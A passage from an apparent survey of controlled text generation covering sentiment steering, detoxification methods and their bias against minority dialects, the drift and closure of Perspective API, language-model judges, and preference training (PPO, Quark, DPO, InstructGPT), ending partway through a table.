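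Dekoninck and colleagues tested this with Llama-2-13b on 1,000 negative film reviews. On a scale from 0 to 1, positive sentiment averaged 0.201 without steering, 0.264 with the instruction alone and 0.398 with PREADD. The union formula scored 0.393, and adding a sentiment classifier raised that to 0.466, still below the midpoint of the scale. GPT-4, judging sentiment and relevance together, chose the version with the classifier in 47% of comparisons and PREADD in 32%, and rated the rest as ties.

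### Gaps in the scores

Much of the apparent progress depends on how the researchers measured it. Even a list of complaints such as "wasted wasted wasted" can count as accurate. The classifier in the DExperts test had to label every text positive or negative, so a plain factual sentence counted as a success or a failure depending on which label it received.

Changing the subject can also raise accuracy. One review in the PREADD test called a film boring, oppressive and dark. PREADD continued it by moving on to a sequel with better actors, which the reviewer could "really appreciate". The continuation is positive and readable, but it doesn't make the review of the first film any more favorable.

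Perplexity would not show that a text had switched to another film, since the text could still be fluent. It also depends on the sampling method. FUDGE's perplexity in the PREADD test was less than half that of unsteered OPT, mainly because FUDGE chose from the 100 most probable tokens while the other methods sampled from all of them. A few outliers can also distort the average. PPLM's average perplexity of 142 in the DExperts test came from occasional texts with extremely high perplexity, so a typical PPLM text had a lower perplexity than that.

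Relevance scores are meant to detect a change of subject, and PREADD's lower score fits the example of the sequel. But the scores measure similarity of topic, so they can miss contradictions. "The acting is superb" contradicts "The acting is terrible" but stays on topic, and it may score higher than a sensible turn, such as praise for the music after criticism of the plot. Human ratings of fit with the prompt are more trustworthy, but the researchers collected them for only a fraction of the texts.

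### Opposing contexts since 2025

By 2026, one method could produce positive continuations almost as often after negative prompts as after neutral ones. In *From Black Box to Controller*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) amplify selected features inside the model and compare their results with the figures Liu and colleagues published for older methods. With weak amplification, 72% of continuations were positive after neutral prompts and 36% after negative ones. With stronger amplification, both figures were 98%, with a perplexity of 34. Amplifying the features further raised the figure for negative prompts by less than a percentage point and increased perplexity to 126.

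The comparison with DExperts is uneven because Chen and colleagues steered GPT-2 Small, while the older figures come from GPT-2 Large, which was also used to select the original prompts. Their sentiment results also include no measure of relevance to the prompt, so a method that ignored the prompt altogether could score 98% on both sets. They also tested Gemma-2-2B, a newer model, which continued negative prompts positively 41% of the time without steering and 74% with it. If these were the original prompts, as the reuse of the older figures suggests, many did not lead Gemma to negative continuations as they had GPT-2.

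Longer prompts can still strongly affect the sentiment of a continuation. In *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026), researchers gave Llama and OLMo models a story and told them to finish it. The average negative sentiment score over ten endings was often at or near the maximum of 1. The researchers then hid sentences from the story to find which ones had to be removed for the ending to stop being negative. They did not ask for a happy ending, so the experiment measures the story's effect on sentiment but not how well a request could counteract it.

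In *SENSESHIFT*, Masoudian, Frohmann and colleagues (2026) asked models to replace a random sentence in a story or review with one whose sentiment, chosen at random between −1 and 1, could conflict with the surrounding text. Their own model has at most 395 million parameters and reads the text on both sides of the gap. It followed the requested sentiment better than instruction-tuned models many times its size, in a comparison that included models of up to 120 billion parameters. But the automatic scorer VADER supplied both the training labels and the test scores, which favours a model trained on those labels over one that only received a prompt. Human annotators also preferred the small model for sentiment, although they compared it only with a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter Gemma.

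Chatbots also have a default tone that can work against the one requested. *ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly -- Until It Does Not* (2025) reports that GPT-4 tended to answer negatively worded questions in a more reassuring tone, and on sensitive subjects gave much the same answer whatever the user's tone. This is useful when a user wants a calm reply to an angry message, but not when they want a bleak ending to a story. The default can also return after the model has complied at first. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), three chatbots asked to be sarcastic or cold drifted towards their usual manner over 100 turns.

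## 2021 to 2026: what toxicity scores miss and what detoxification costs

By 2021, researchers could bring a model's toxicity scores close to zero, and two groups examined the other effects of doing so. People also judged the text less toxic, but most of the remaining high scores were classifier errors, and the models had become worse at handling text by and about minorities. Later work examined the scoring tool, Perspective API, because its scores for the same sentences changed over time. The service is about to close, and language models are replacing it for much of this scoring.

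### Three ways to lower the scores

Welbl and colleagues, then at DeepMind, trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web text. The makers of C4 had already removed pages containing certain swear words and slurs, so only 0.6% of its documents scored as toxic, compared with 4.3% of GPT-2's training text. The researchers tried three interventions:

1. They filtered the training data. They scored every document with Perspective API, removed those above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents.
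2. They filtered the outputs. A separate classifier, trained on comments from news sites, scored each continuation. If the score was not below 0.01, the model tried again, up to four times in all. If every attempt failed, the program returned the one with the lowest score.
3. They used PPLM, with 15 updates for every token.

The table shows the toxicity probability on RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations per prompt.

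| Intervention | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.87 |
| Training data filtered at 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| Training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| PPLM | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Filtered outputs | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| All three, with training data filtered at 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Filtering the outputs was the simplest of the three methods and worked best. PPLM did better than in the test by Liu and colleagues, where it barely changed the toxicity probability. Welbl and colleagues gave the steered and unsteered models the same number of attempts, so a difference in attempts cannot explain the fall from 0.44 to 0.25. PPLM can evidently work on ordinary web sentences, but it may depend on tuning, since Welbl and colleagues tuned both the step size and the number of updates to their model.

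### What human readers thought

For each version of the model, people rated 300 continuations of up to 100 tokens. At least three raters from a pool of 49 judged each one. They also saw the prompt and decided whether the continuation added to the prompt's toxicity. The instructions gave the example "Poor people don't deserve to live in", which is toxic if it ends with "nice houses" but not if it ends with "squalor", although neither ending is offensive by itself.

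The average human rating fell as the average Perspective score fell, so the interventions made the text less toxic. But after the strongest interventions, people judged most of the texts that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. With all three interventions combined, the researchers could find only three texts in that range to show to raters.

After detoxification, false alarms would make up a larger share of the high scores even if the classifier were as accurate as before. Suppose the classifier catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 500 of 10,000 texts are toxic, it flags 450 of them and 95 harmless ones, so 17% of its alarms are false. If detoxification leaves only 20 toxic texts in the 10,000, the classifier flags 18 of them and about 100 harmless ones, so 85% of its alarms are false.

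The errors were also systematic. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all texts from the unfiltered model and in 4.1% of its texts that scored above 0.5. It appeared in 30.2% of the texts that scored above 0.5 from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. One of the researchers read 50 flagged texts and judged about a third to be harmless, a third toxic and a third unclear.

Human ratings are an imperfect standard. Agreement between the raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The instructions left unclear whether sarcasm, a neutral report of a crime or a quoted insult should count as toxic. Even so, Welbl and colleagues doubted that lowering the classifier's scores further would make any difference to readers, and a method that lowers a toxicity probability from 0.05 to 0.01 may mostly be avoiding words that the classifier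 misjudges.

### What filtering cost the model

Training on filtered data made the model worse at predicting text. Loss per token, the usual measure, is the natural logarithm of perplexity. The unfiltered model had a loss of 2.37 on C4 (a perplexity of 10.7). The strictest filter raised the loss to about 2.62 (a perplexity of 13.7), which was the loss of an unfiltered model with 417 million parameters, less than a third of the size.

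Part of this increase is intended, since a model that gives insults a low probability is less likely to write them. The strictest filter raised the loss by 0.9 on documents that scored 0.5 or more, which multiplies perplexity by about 2.5. But it also raised the loss by 0.17 on documents that scored below 0.1, multiplying perplexity by 1.2. On a test of guessing the last word of a long passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, below the smaller model's 41.9%.

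Raters noticed little of this damage. The share of continuations they found grammatical, comprehensible and consistent with the prompt changed by no more than four percentage points under any intervention. Short continuations may be too easy a task to reveal the damage. Researchers have since tested on newer models whether the benefits of filtering the training data outweigh the harms.

Filtering raised the loss more for some subjects than for others. On Wikipedia sentences about actors, the unfiltered model had nearly the same loss for women and men (3.414 and 3.412), but after filtering the loss was higher for women. Among the ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering, and their loss rose the most.

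Filtering the outputs raised the loss by only 0.09 to 0.13 for every group, but Welbl and colleagues proved that the loss can rise very little even when a filter is severely biased. If a filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, it raises the loss per token by at most −(ln ε) / n, where n is the number of tokens. Suppose a filter rejects 99 of every 100 texts about female actors, so the system hardly ever writes about them. The probability of each such text falls to no less than a hundredth of what it was, which adds at most ln 100, or 4.6, to the loss of the whole text. For a text of 100 tokens, that is at most 0.046 per token.

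### African-American English

Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, looked for the same harm in four methods: PPLM, GeDi, further training on clean text, and output filtering. They applied the methods to the medium-sized GPT-2 and measured how each one except output filtering, which does not change the model's probabilities, affected the perplexity of existing tweets. The earlier experiments measured the perplexity of text that the steered model had written. Here, high perplexity means that the steered model gives a low probability to something a person wrote.

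PPLM multiplied the perplexity of ordinary non-toxic tweets by 2.1 and that of non-toxic tweets mentioning a minority, with words such as "gay" or "Muslim", by 4.3. Some of the general increase probably came from the toxicity classifiers being trained on news comments, which differ from tweets.

The researchers also used pairs of tweets with the same content, one in African-American English and one in what they call White-aligned English. Plain GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African-American versions. As they increased GeDi's control strength, this ratio rose to almost 400. They used a strength of 0.3 for their main comparison because GeDi's usual strength of 30 made the perplexity almost infinite.

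Perplexity on existing tweets is a harsh test for GeDi because GeDi blocks many tokens entirely. One blocked word is enough to ruin a whole tweet's score, even if GeDi's own text is readable. So the researchers also had crowdworkers judge new text. They cut 50 tweets in each dialect in half, had the models continue them for 30 tokens, and showed each continuation beside one from plain GPT-2. Three people judged each pair.

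Every method produced less toxic text than GPT-2, but most also produced worse text. Quality fell more after prompts in African-American English, in topic, fluency and style. The difference was greatest for staying on topic, where people preferred GeDi's text only half as often after these prompts as after the others. GeDi continued one tweet about confronting a disrespectful man with a fragment about an "unlimited number of vistors". The individual figures are rough because there were 50 prompts per dialect, but the pattern held across methods.

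Welbl and colleagues also tested dialect, using tweets to prompt the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. By the classifier's scores, its toxicity probability was 0.22 after tweets in African-American English and 0.14 after tweets in White-aligned English. Human raters gave average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference well within the margin of error for 100 texts per dialect. So the classifier probably exaggerated the difference between the dialects.

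### How the bias gets into the model

Xu and colleagues blame spurious correlations in the labelled comments, patterns that predict the label without being a reason for it. Some come from the labelling, because many crowdworkers do not know African-American English well and mistake it for rudeness. Others come from the choice of comments, because much online abuse names the minorities it targets. A classifier trained on such data rates text as less likely to be harmless when it contains the dialect or names a minority, and a model trained only on "clean" comments gets few examples of either.

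An invented example shows why stronger control makes this worse. Suppose 10% of all labelled comments are toxic, but 50% of those that contain "gay" are. A classifier that has learned only this pattern gives a friendly sentence a 0.9 chance of being harmless without the word and a 0.5 chance with it. The methods that multiply each token's probability by the classifier's estimate would then reduce the word's probability, relative to a neutral word, to 0.5 / 0.9, or 56%, of what it was. GeDi raises the estimate to the power 30, which would reduce that relative probability to about one 45-millionth of what it was, ignoring GeDi's adjustment for length.

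The experiments do not prove that biased labels are the whole cause. African-American English makes up only about 0.07% of the documents in C4, and a steered model may become less reliable on any kind of text that was rare in its training. The model would then get worse at the dialect even if the labels were fair. Rarity would not explain as easily why the model also gets worse on text that mentions common words such as "gay".

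Xu and colleagues warn that after detoxification, speakers of a dialect may have to change how they write to get useful answers, and a chatbot may refuse to discuss some groups. They mention Zo, a Microsoft chatbot that would talk about Christianity but not Islam. They expect the same problem when developers control sentiment, because sentiment datasets associate some racial groups with negative text.

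Welbl and colleagues reply that the trade-off may not be inevitable, since detoxification with a less biased classifier could remove toxicity without removing the dialect. Researchers could change the labels themselves or the instructions to labellers, for example by telling them which dialect a comment is in, though better labels cost more. They could also train classifiers to ignore misleading patterns, but Xu and colleagues considered the techniques available in 2021 far from perfect.

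People also disagree about what a model should be allowed to write. Some groups use slurs among themselves without offence. Welbl and colleagues argue that a language model belongs to no group and should not use these words, but they accept that some applications may need a different rule. A rule against writing these words need not stop a model from understanding them in a prompt. This favours filtering outputs rather than training data, because a model that has never seen a dialect can neither write nor understand it.

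### Why a classifier misjudges prompted text

Even with fair labels, a classifier may fail because the prompt determines the kind of text it scores. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes output filtering with the formula behind PPLM. The classifier's estimate in that formula is learned from forum comments, but each prompt leads to a different mixture of texts, in which patterns from the forum may not hold.

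Grammar is their main example. If rude commenters make more mistakes than polite ones, a classifier can learn that mistakes indicate toxicity. It then misses the grammatical insults that a language model writes. To test this, the researchers had GPT-3 insert mistakes into toxic training comments and harmless test comments. The trained classifier classified only 6% of the test comments correctly. The test was extreme because they had also flipped a quarter of the labels so that grammar would predict the label more reliably.

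They then sampled 200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and built a second set from a template, in which a member of some profession makes a "creative" but controversial or hateful statement in a heated conversation. GPT-3 wrote five continuations of each prompt, and people labelled half of the continuations. Agreement between Perspective API and the human labels, measured with Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.36 on the first set and 0.15 on the second. Perspective was trained on online comments, which the template texts resembled less. On the template texts, the error of the researchers' own classifier also varied widely with small changes in the prompt's wording.

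Their remedy, invariant learning, tries to find patterns that hold everywhere. It divides the training comments into groups, called environments, in which the misleading patterns differ in strength. The training then penalises a classifier that performs unevenly across the groups. This requires knowing how to divide the comments, and the researchers proposed a way to do it without identifying the misleading patterns first:

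1. Damage the comments so that their meaning is lost, for example by scrambling the words or keeping only information such as who wrote them.
2. Train a simple predictor of toxicity on what remains. Anything it can still predict must come from a misleading pattern.
3. Group the original comments by this predictor's output, and train the real classifier across the groups.

The remedy did not help significantly when the researchers had only forum comments. When they also had samples of the prompted text to help choose the penalty's strength, the remedy still made no significant difference on RealToxicityPrompts. On the template texts, the best version reduced the classifier's loss from 1.02 to 0.69.

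That gain is less impressive than it looks, because a classifier that answered 0.5 for every text would also have a loss of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. The F1 score combines the share of toxic texts a classifier flags with the share of flagged texts that are actually toxic. It rose only from 0.14 to 0.18 out of 1, and it varied a good deal between training runs. The remedy seems to have made the classifier less confident in its mistakes without making it much better at recognising toxic text.

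### The same sentences, scored again

Jigsaw retrained Perspective API from time to time, partly to reduce its biases. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 and compared the scores with those from 2020. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, even though 232 prompts had changed from non-toxic to toxic. The number of complete sentences in the top quarter of the scale had fallen from 25,000 to about 5,000, and the number in the bottom quarter had grown to about 49,000.

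Many researchers then scored new continuations themselves but kept the 2020 labels for the prompts. This mismatch made models look less toxic than they did when researchers rescored the prompts too. Under the new scores, about 10,000 of the prompts labelled toxic were no longer toxic. These prompts led to milder continuations than the other prompts labelled toxic but harsher ones than most non-toxic prompts, so moving them to the non-toxic group raises the average toxicity of both groups.

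Rankings changed as well. HELM, a Stanford University benchmark, compared 37 models on 1,000 of the prompts and added new models over time without rescoring the earlier ones. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the continuations in April 2023, when HELM was only about six months old. The share of toxic continuations changed for 13 models, and 24 models moved in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%.

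Comparisons between detoxification methods had the same problem. The paper introducing a method called UDDIA took its rivals' scores from the DExperts experiment of 2021. UDDIA's expected maximum toxicity was 0.332 at publication, and 0.236 when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same texts a few months later. After they rescored every method, UDDIA looked worse relative to the others, and further training on clean text looked better. A new method with recent scores can beat an old one with old scores even if its text is no less toxic.

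Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that researchers publish their continuations, record the date of scoring and rescore every text in a comparison. For a benchmark that keeps growing, they suggest keeping a fixed set of control sentences and rescoring everything if the scores for those sentences change.

### The closure of Perspective API

Nobody will be able to rescore text with Perspective API from 1 January 2027. In the closure notice, Jigsaw said that AI had advanced and demand for a stand-alone tool had fallen. It stopped accepting access requests in February 2026 and is not helping users move to another service.

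Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, surveyed 241 papers to find out how much research had depended on the Perspective API. Of these, 83 compared it with other classifiers, 61 used it to judge the output of language models, 50 to measure toxicity in online discussions, and 29 to filter training data. The other 18 were critiques. The service was popular partly because it was free, fast and available in 18 languages, and partly because so many other researchers used it.

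The survey identifies weaknesses that matter for the experiments on prompted text:

- Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its published documentation. A 20-token continuation fits easily, but an insult at the end of a long story would not count.
- It scored each text without its context. A reply that condemns a slur can receive the same treatment as an attack that uses it.
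- Its public definition requires both rudeness and a likelihood of driving people away, but the labellers could mark a comment as toxic for either reason alone.
- Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a dataset in which half the texts were toxic.

The last point changes what a score means. Suppose a score of 0.9 is exactly right for such a dataset, so that toxic texts are nine times as likely as harmless ones to receive it. If only 2% of a model's texts are toxic, the odds that a text with this score is toxic are 9 × 2 / 98, or about 0.18, which is a probability of about 16% rather than 90%. This would help explain why people disagreed with so many high scores after detoxification. Welbl and colleagues described the scores as calibrated probabilities, but that can be true only for data with a share of toxic text similar to that dataset's.

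Hartmann and colleagues also object that researchers used the same tool, Perspective, to filter training data, label examples and grade the resulting models. If Perspective wrongly treats a dialect as toxic, a model that avoids the dialect scores better. They cite DExperts as an example, but it is a milder case than they suggest because its training labels came from people who had rated comments for Jigsaw, not from Perspective's scores. The filtered training data in the DeepMind experiment fits the objection better, though human ratings confirmed that some of the improvement in that experiment was real.

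To preserve a record, the survey scored 5.9 million texts from 77 collections between May and August 2026 and released the scores. Later researchers can use them to check old results or to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts, but not to score a new model's output. A fair comparison between a method from 2027 and DExperts will need the original DExperts continuations and a different judge.

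### Classifiers that could replace it

The most widely used open alternative is Detoxify, a set of classifiers that anyone can download and keep unchanged, which avoids the problem of silent updates. But its developers trained it on comments that Jigsaw released for three public competitions, and it therefore shares Perspective's definition of toxicity and many of its biases. According to its documentation, it may score any profanity as toxic, whatever the tone. It also covers only seven languages.

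OpenAI's moderation service is free and sorts harmful text into 13 categories. Its standard model name always refers to the latest version, so old and new scores may again not be comparable. *Optimus* (2025), which describes a way to fine-tune chatbots safely, tested several classifiers on two kinds of toxic text. The average F1 score was 70% for Perspective, 74.5% for OpenAI's service and 90.3% for the researchers' own classifiers. They built these from Llama 2 chat models, using the models' tendency to refuse toxic requests.

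Guard models are language models trained to check the inputs or outputs of other models. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are two examples with downloadable weights. According to Hartmann and colleagues, both can take a written policy along with the text, so the user can define what counts as harmful. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark, however, lists both as unable to use risk categories defined by the user, and names OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard among the models that can. A researcher who needs a particular definition of toxicity should therefore test whether a guard model follows it.

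Guard models also differ greatly in accuracy. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) compares them on six collections of chatbot responses labeled for safety. The largest version of ShieldGemma (27 billion parameters) averages an F1 score of 66%, and gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion) averages 81%. The collections cover dangerous advice and other harms as well as insults, so the ranking may differ for toxicity alone.

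### Language models as judges

Many researchers now ask a general-purpose language model to rate toxicity. Website owners are starting to do the same. In the support thread *Discourse Google Perspective API*, users of the forum software Discourse ask what should replace Perspective and are advised to use Discourse's general AI tools.

The broadest recent test is *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026). Fifteen people rated each of 521 sentences for toxicity on a scale from 1 to 7, and ten people rated each of 501 sentences for sentiment. Ten language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, then rated the same sentences using three kinds of prompt and four rating scales.

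For toxicity, the models' average ratings differed from the human average by 0.16 points, while Detoxify's average was 1.03 points too low and Perspective's was 0.82 points too low. This comparison puts the classifiers at a disadvantage because Vaugrante and Hagendorff converted the classifiers' 0-to-1 scores to a 1-to-7 scale, although the scores measure likelihood, not severity. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about US immigration, rejected both tools for this reason and instead used small language models, whose ratings correlated reasonably well with people's.

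The models were less reliable on single sentences than on averages. The typical error was more than half a point in 83% of the set-ups for toxicity and 3% for sentiment. People also agreed less about toxicity (alpha 0.68) than about sentiment (0.86). The choice of model had the largest effect, but the design of the test also mattered. A scale from −3 to 3 made the models rate toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, perhaps because zero looks like "neutral". Detailed prompts with examples reduced the average error from 0.21 to 0.12 points.

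Other tests give mixed results on whether language models judge toxicity better than trained classifiers. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), small classifiers trained on the same dataset did slightly better than large language models, while Perspective did no better than chance. Perspective had not learned that dataset's definition of toxicity, so part of its failure may come from a difference of definition. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025), which covers nine languages, finds the reverse. Only in Chinese did its trained toxicity classifier agree with people better than every language-model judge did, and in the other languages its agreement with people was poor.

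High agreement can also mean that the test was easy. In *Toxicity Red-Teaming*, GPT-4o-mini agreed with human judgements on 93% of 400 items, and its accuracy on two collections of hate speech ranged from 93% in Tamil to 99% in English. But much hate speech is explicit, and models did much worse on the subtle harm in de Wynter and colleagues' test.

Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, asked how many human raters a model could replace. They used 120 online comments, each judged by at least 50 members of a group. They asked a model what percentage of a group, such as women, would find a comment toxic, rather than whether the comment was toxic. One answer from a GPT model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own judgements.

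That is useful but not very precise. If 30% of women would find a comment toxic, the average of five yes-or-no votes is typically off by about 20 percentage points, and the average of three by 26. Extra votes also help more than extra answers from a model. The expected squared error of an average of k answers is

μ² + γV + (1 − γ)V / k

Here μ is the bias that all the answers share, V is the variance of a single answer, and γ is the correlation between the answers' errors. Only the last term shrinks as k grows. Votes from randomly chosen members of the group have no shared bias and independent errors, so their average keeps improving. A model gives nearly the same answer each time, and asking it again does little to correct its bias.

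Amin and colleagues also found that letting a model reason first could make its estimates worse, apparently because it then applied a rule for toxicity instead of predicting what people would think. They advise using human raters for small or very specific groups, which a model has seen little text about. Those are often the groups whose language the older classifiers misjudged.

People will still need to do some of the rating, and the work is unpleasant. Among the raters in the DeepMind experiment, 62% reported at some point that it affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise open models in a fixed version, with the full instructions published. A language-model judge that runs on a company's server can change without notice, as Perspective did, and its prompt can also differ between experiments.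 Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite a review of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of studies that used a language-model judge had compared it with human judgements.

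## 2022 to 2026: preference-trained models and the prompts that still change their tone

Preference training changes a model's weights so that people, or a program imitating their judgements, rate its outputs more highly. This helps explain why chatbots seldom insult a user who asks an ordinary question. But people also rate a model highly for doing what they asked. Preference-trained models therefore follow instructions about tone more closely than base models do, and in 2022 that included instructions to be offensive.

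### Reward minus a penalty

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2 to continue book passages cheerfully. They showed people a passage with four possible continuations of up to 24 tokens and asked them to pick the most "positive and happy" one. They used these choices to train a reward model, a copy of the language model that outputs a single number, the reward, for each continuation. Continuations that people are more likely to choose get higher rewards.

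The language model then wrote two million continuations. After each batch, an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the model to raise this quantity:

R = r − β × log(new probability / old probability)

Here r is the reward, and the old and new probabilities are the ones the original and new models assign to the text. The logarithm, averaged over the new model's own texts, is the KL divergence from the original model, and β sets the penalty per unit of divergence. As in PPLM, the penalty keeps the text coherent, which matters here because the raters judged only the mood.

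The best possible balance between reward and penalty has a simple form:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

In the cold soup example, the original model gave "smiled" a probability of 0.30 and "shrugged" 0.70. Suppose the reward is 1 for "smiled" and −1 for "shrugged". With β = 1, the best probability for "smiled" is 0.76. Both words then have the same R, about 0.07, so shifting more probability to either gains nothing. With β = 0.5, the best probability for "smiled" rises to 0.96.

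This is the formula behind PPLM in another form. If the reward is the logarithm of a classifier's estimate p(a | x), the trained model should produce texts in proportion to p(a | x)^(1/β) × p(x). Setting β to 1 gives Bayes' rule, and a smaller β acts like a higher control strength. Preference training scores finished texts, whereas the decoding-time methods have to predict from a few words how a text will end. The trained model also generates at its normal speed. In practice, training stops short of the best balance. Ziegler and colleagues could calculate the optimum for a small model with a known reward, and the trained model was still clearly short of it after two million continuations.

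For the cheerful model, Ziegler and colleagues adjusted β during training to hold the KL divergence at about 10, or roughly 0.4 per token over 24 tokens. That is nearly as large a shift per token as the request for praise produced after the cold soup. About 5,000 human choices were enough to train a model whose continuations people preferred to the original's 88% of the time on 1,024 new passages. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that sentiment needs few examples because a language model already represents it, as Radford and colleagues had found in 2017.

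In one passage used as a prompt, three people who want to help some terrified villagers walk up to a senior constable in a police station. The original model continued with lines such as "Hello, can I help you?" In all three samples from the trained model, the constable smiles, and in one his eyes also twinkle.

A second model learned from a classifier of Amazon reviews instead of human choices. People preferred the model trained on human choices in 77% of passages. A classifier of product reviews is evidently a poor guide to whether a scene in a novel is happy. But human choices are also noisy. Two labellers picked the same continuation out of four only 38% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

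In one training run, a programming error reversed the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the error also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, so the model was trained towards the worst ratings while still writing natural English. The labellers' instructions were to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote nothing else, even for innocent passages. The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only when training had finished. Because the penalty keeps text fluent whatever the reward favours, fluent text can still have the wrong attribute.

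### Sorting outputs into groups

PPO needs an extra model to stabilise it and is sensitive to its settings. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, replaced it with ordinary next-token training:

1. The model continues a large set of prompts, and a scorer rates each continuation. For toxicity, the scorer was Perspective API.
2. The program sorts all the continuations by score, divides them into five equal groups and gives each group its own label.
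3. The model trains to predict each continuation with its group's label in the input, under a KL penalty that keeps it near the original model.
4. The model writes new continuations with the best group's label in the input. The program adds them to the collection and repeats the process.

After training, Quark puts its best label in front of every prompt, as a CTRL user does with a control code. Gehman and colleagues tried a "nontoxic" label in 2020, but almost every training document carried it. Quark's best label marks only the top fifth of its training texts, and the standard for that fifth rises as the model improves.

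Lu and colleagues used GPT-2 Large and the test prompts from the DExperts experiments. The last two columns show the share of continuations that a classifier judged positive when each method steered towards positive sentiment.

| Method | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Positive, neutral prompts | Positive, negative prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.520 | 50% | 0% |
| DExperts | 0.128 | 94% | 36% |
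| PPO | 0.044 | 94% | 43% |
| Quark | 0.035 | 95% | 47% |

The toxicity comparison favours the two trained models because Perspective API was used both to reward them in training and to score them in evaluation. Lu and colleagues also copied the DExperts score from the 2021 paper, although Perspective API's scores had probably shifted by 2022. For fluency, they copied the older methods' perplexities from the same paper. Those figures probably look too high beside Quark's 12, since plain GPT-2 has a perplexity of 25 in the DExperts paper but 11 in Lu and colleagues' toxicity table.

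Human raters saw smaller differences. They judged Quark's text less toxic than plain GPT-2's in 21% of comparisons and more toxic in 7%. Against PPO, the two figures were equal at 12%. They were also equal against GPT-2 with further training on clean text, even though that model's toxicity probability was 0.360, ten times Quark's. People who read one continuation at a time can miss a drop that is large by Perspective's measure.

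The prompt still strongly affected sentiment. Even Quark, which was trained specifically to be positive, continued more than half of the negative prompts negatively. The classifier that scored the results had also supplied the training reward, but here people agreed that Quark ranked above DExperts. They found Quark's text more positive in 32% of comparisons and less positive in 18%.

### Preferences without a reward model

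Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, dropped the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, turns the formula for the best balance around, so that the reward follows from the two probabilities:

r = β × log(new probability / old probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

For two continuations of the same prompt, the last term is the same and cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. Rafailov and colleagues then use a standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that people prefer A to B depends only on the difference between the rewards:

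P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × log(new A / old A) − β × log(new B / old B))

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Training adjusts the language model so that these probabilities predict the recorded choices as well as possible. A pair of responses counts for more when the model currently ranks it wrongly, and a simpler version without this weighting could make the model produce degenerate text.

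The two routes agree in the cold soup example. Before training, the new and old probabilities are equal, so the formula gives "smiled" a 50% chance of being the preferred word. When its probability reaches 0.76, the logarithms for the two words are 0.93 and −1.07. They differ by 2, as do the rewards of 1 and −1, and the formula gives "smiled" an 88% chance of being preferred.

For the sentiment experiment, Rafailov and colleagues first trained GPT-2 Large on film reviews from the website IMDb. Given the beginning of a review, the model had to continue it positively. The researchers used a sentiment classifier instead of human raters to pick the better of two continuations. Since the classifier's score was the true reward, they could measure exactly how much of it each method obtained.

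The experiment plotted average reward against KL divergence from the original model, because comparing rewards alone would favour whichever method had moved furthest from that model. It covered 22 training runs with different settings, with both quantities measured every 100 steps. DPO had the highest reward at every level of divergence, even when PPO received the classifier's own scores instead of a reward learned from choices. The two methods pursue the same objective, so the gap reflects how well each one optimises it.

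The graph averages over all the test reviews, so it does not show whether negative openings were harder to continue positively. On a separate dialogue test, picking the best of 128 responses from an ordinary model did about as well as DPO, but this method requires generating 128 responses to every question. Because DPO is simple, it is also convenient for researchers studying how training suppresses toxicity inside a model.

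### InstructGPT under three instructions

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by applying preference training to GPT-3. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers to a wide range of requests and ranked between four and nine of the model's responses to each prompt. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then used PPO with a KL penalty to train the language model to score higher on it.

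This training made the model worse at some standard tests, such as answering questions about a passage. Raising the KL penalty to 100 times its usual strength did not restore the lost performance, but mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text restored most of it.

OpenAI's researchers tested toxicity on 5,000 openings from RealToxicityPrompts. They preceded each opening with no instruction, a request for a polite, respectful and unbiased completion, or a request for "maximally biased and offensive language". The table gives the average toxicity score for models with 175 billion parameters. "Sample answers only" is a GPT-3 trained on the contractors' answers but not on their rankings.

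| Instruction | GPT-3 | Sample answers only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
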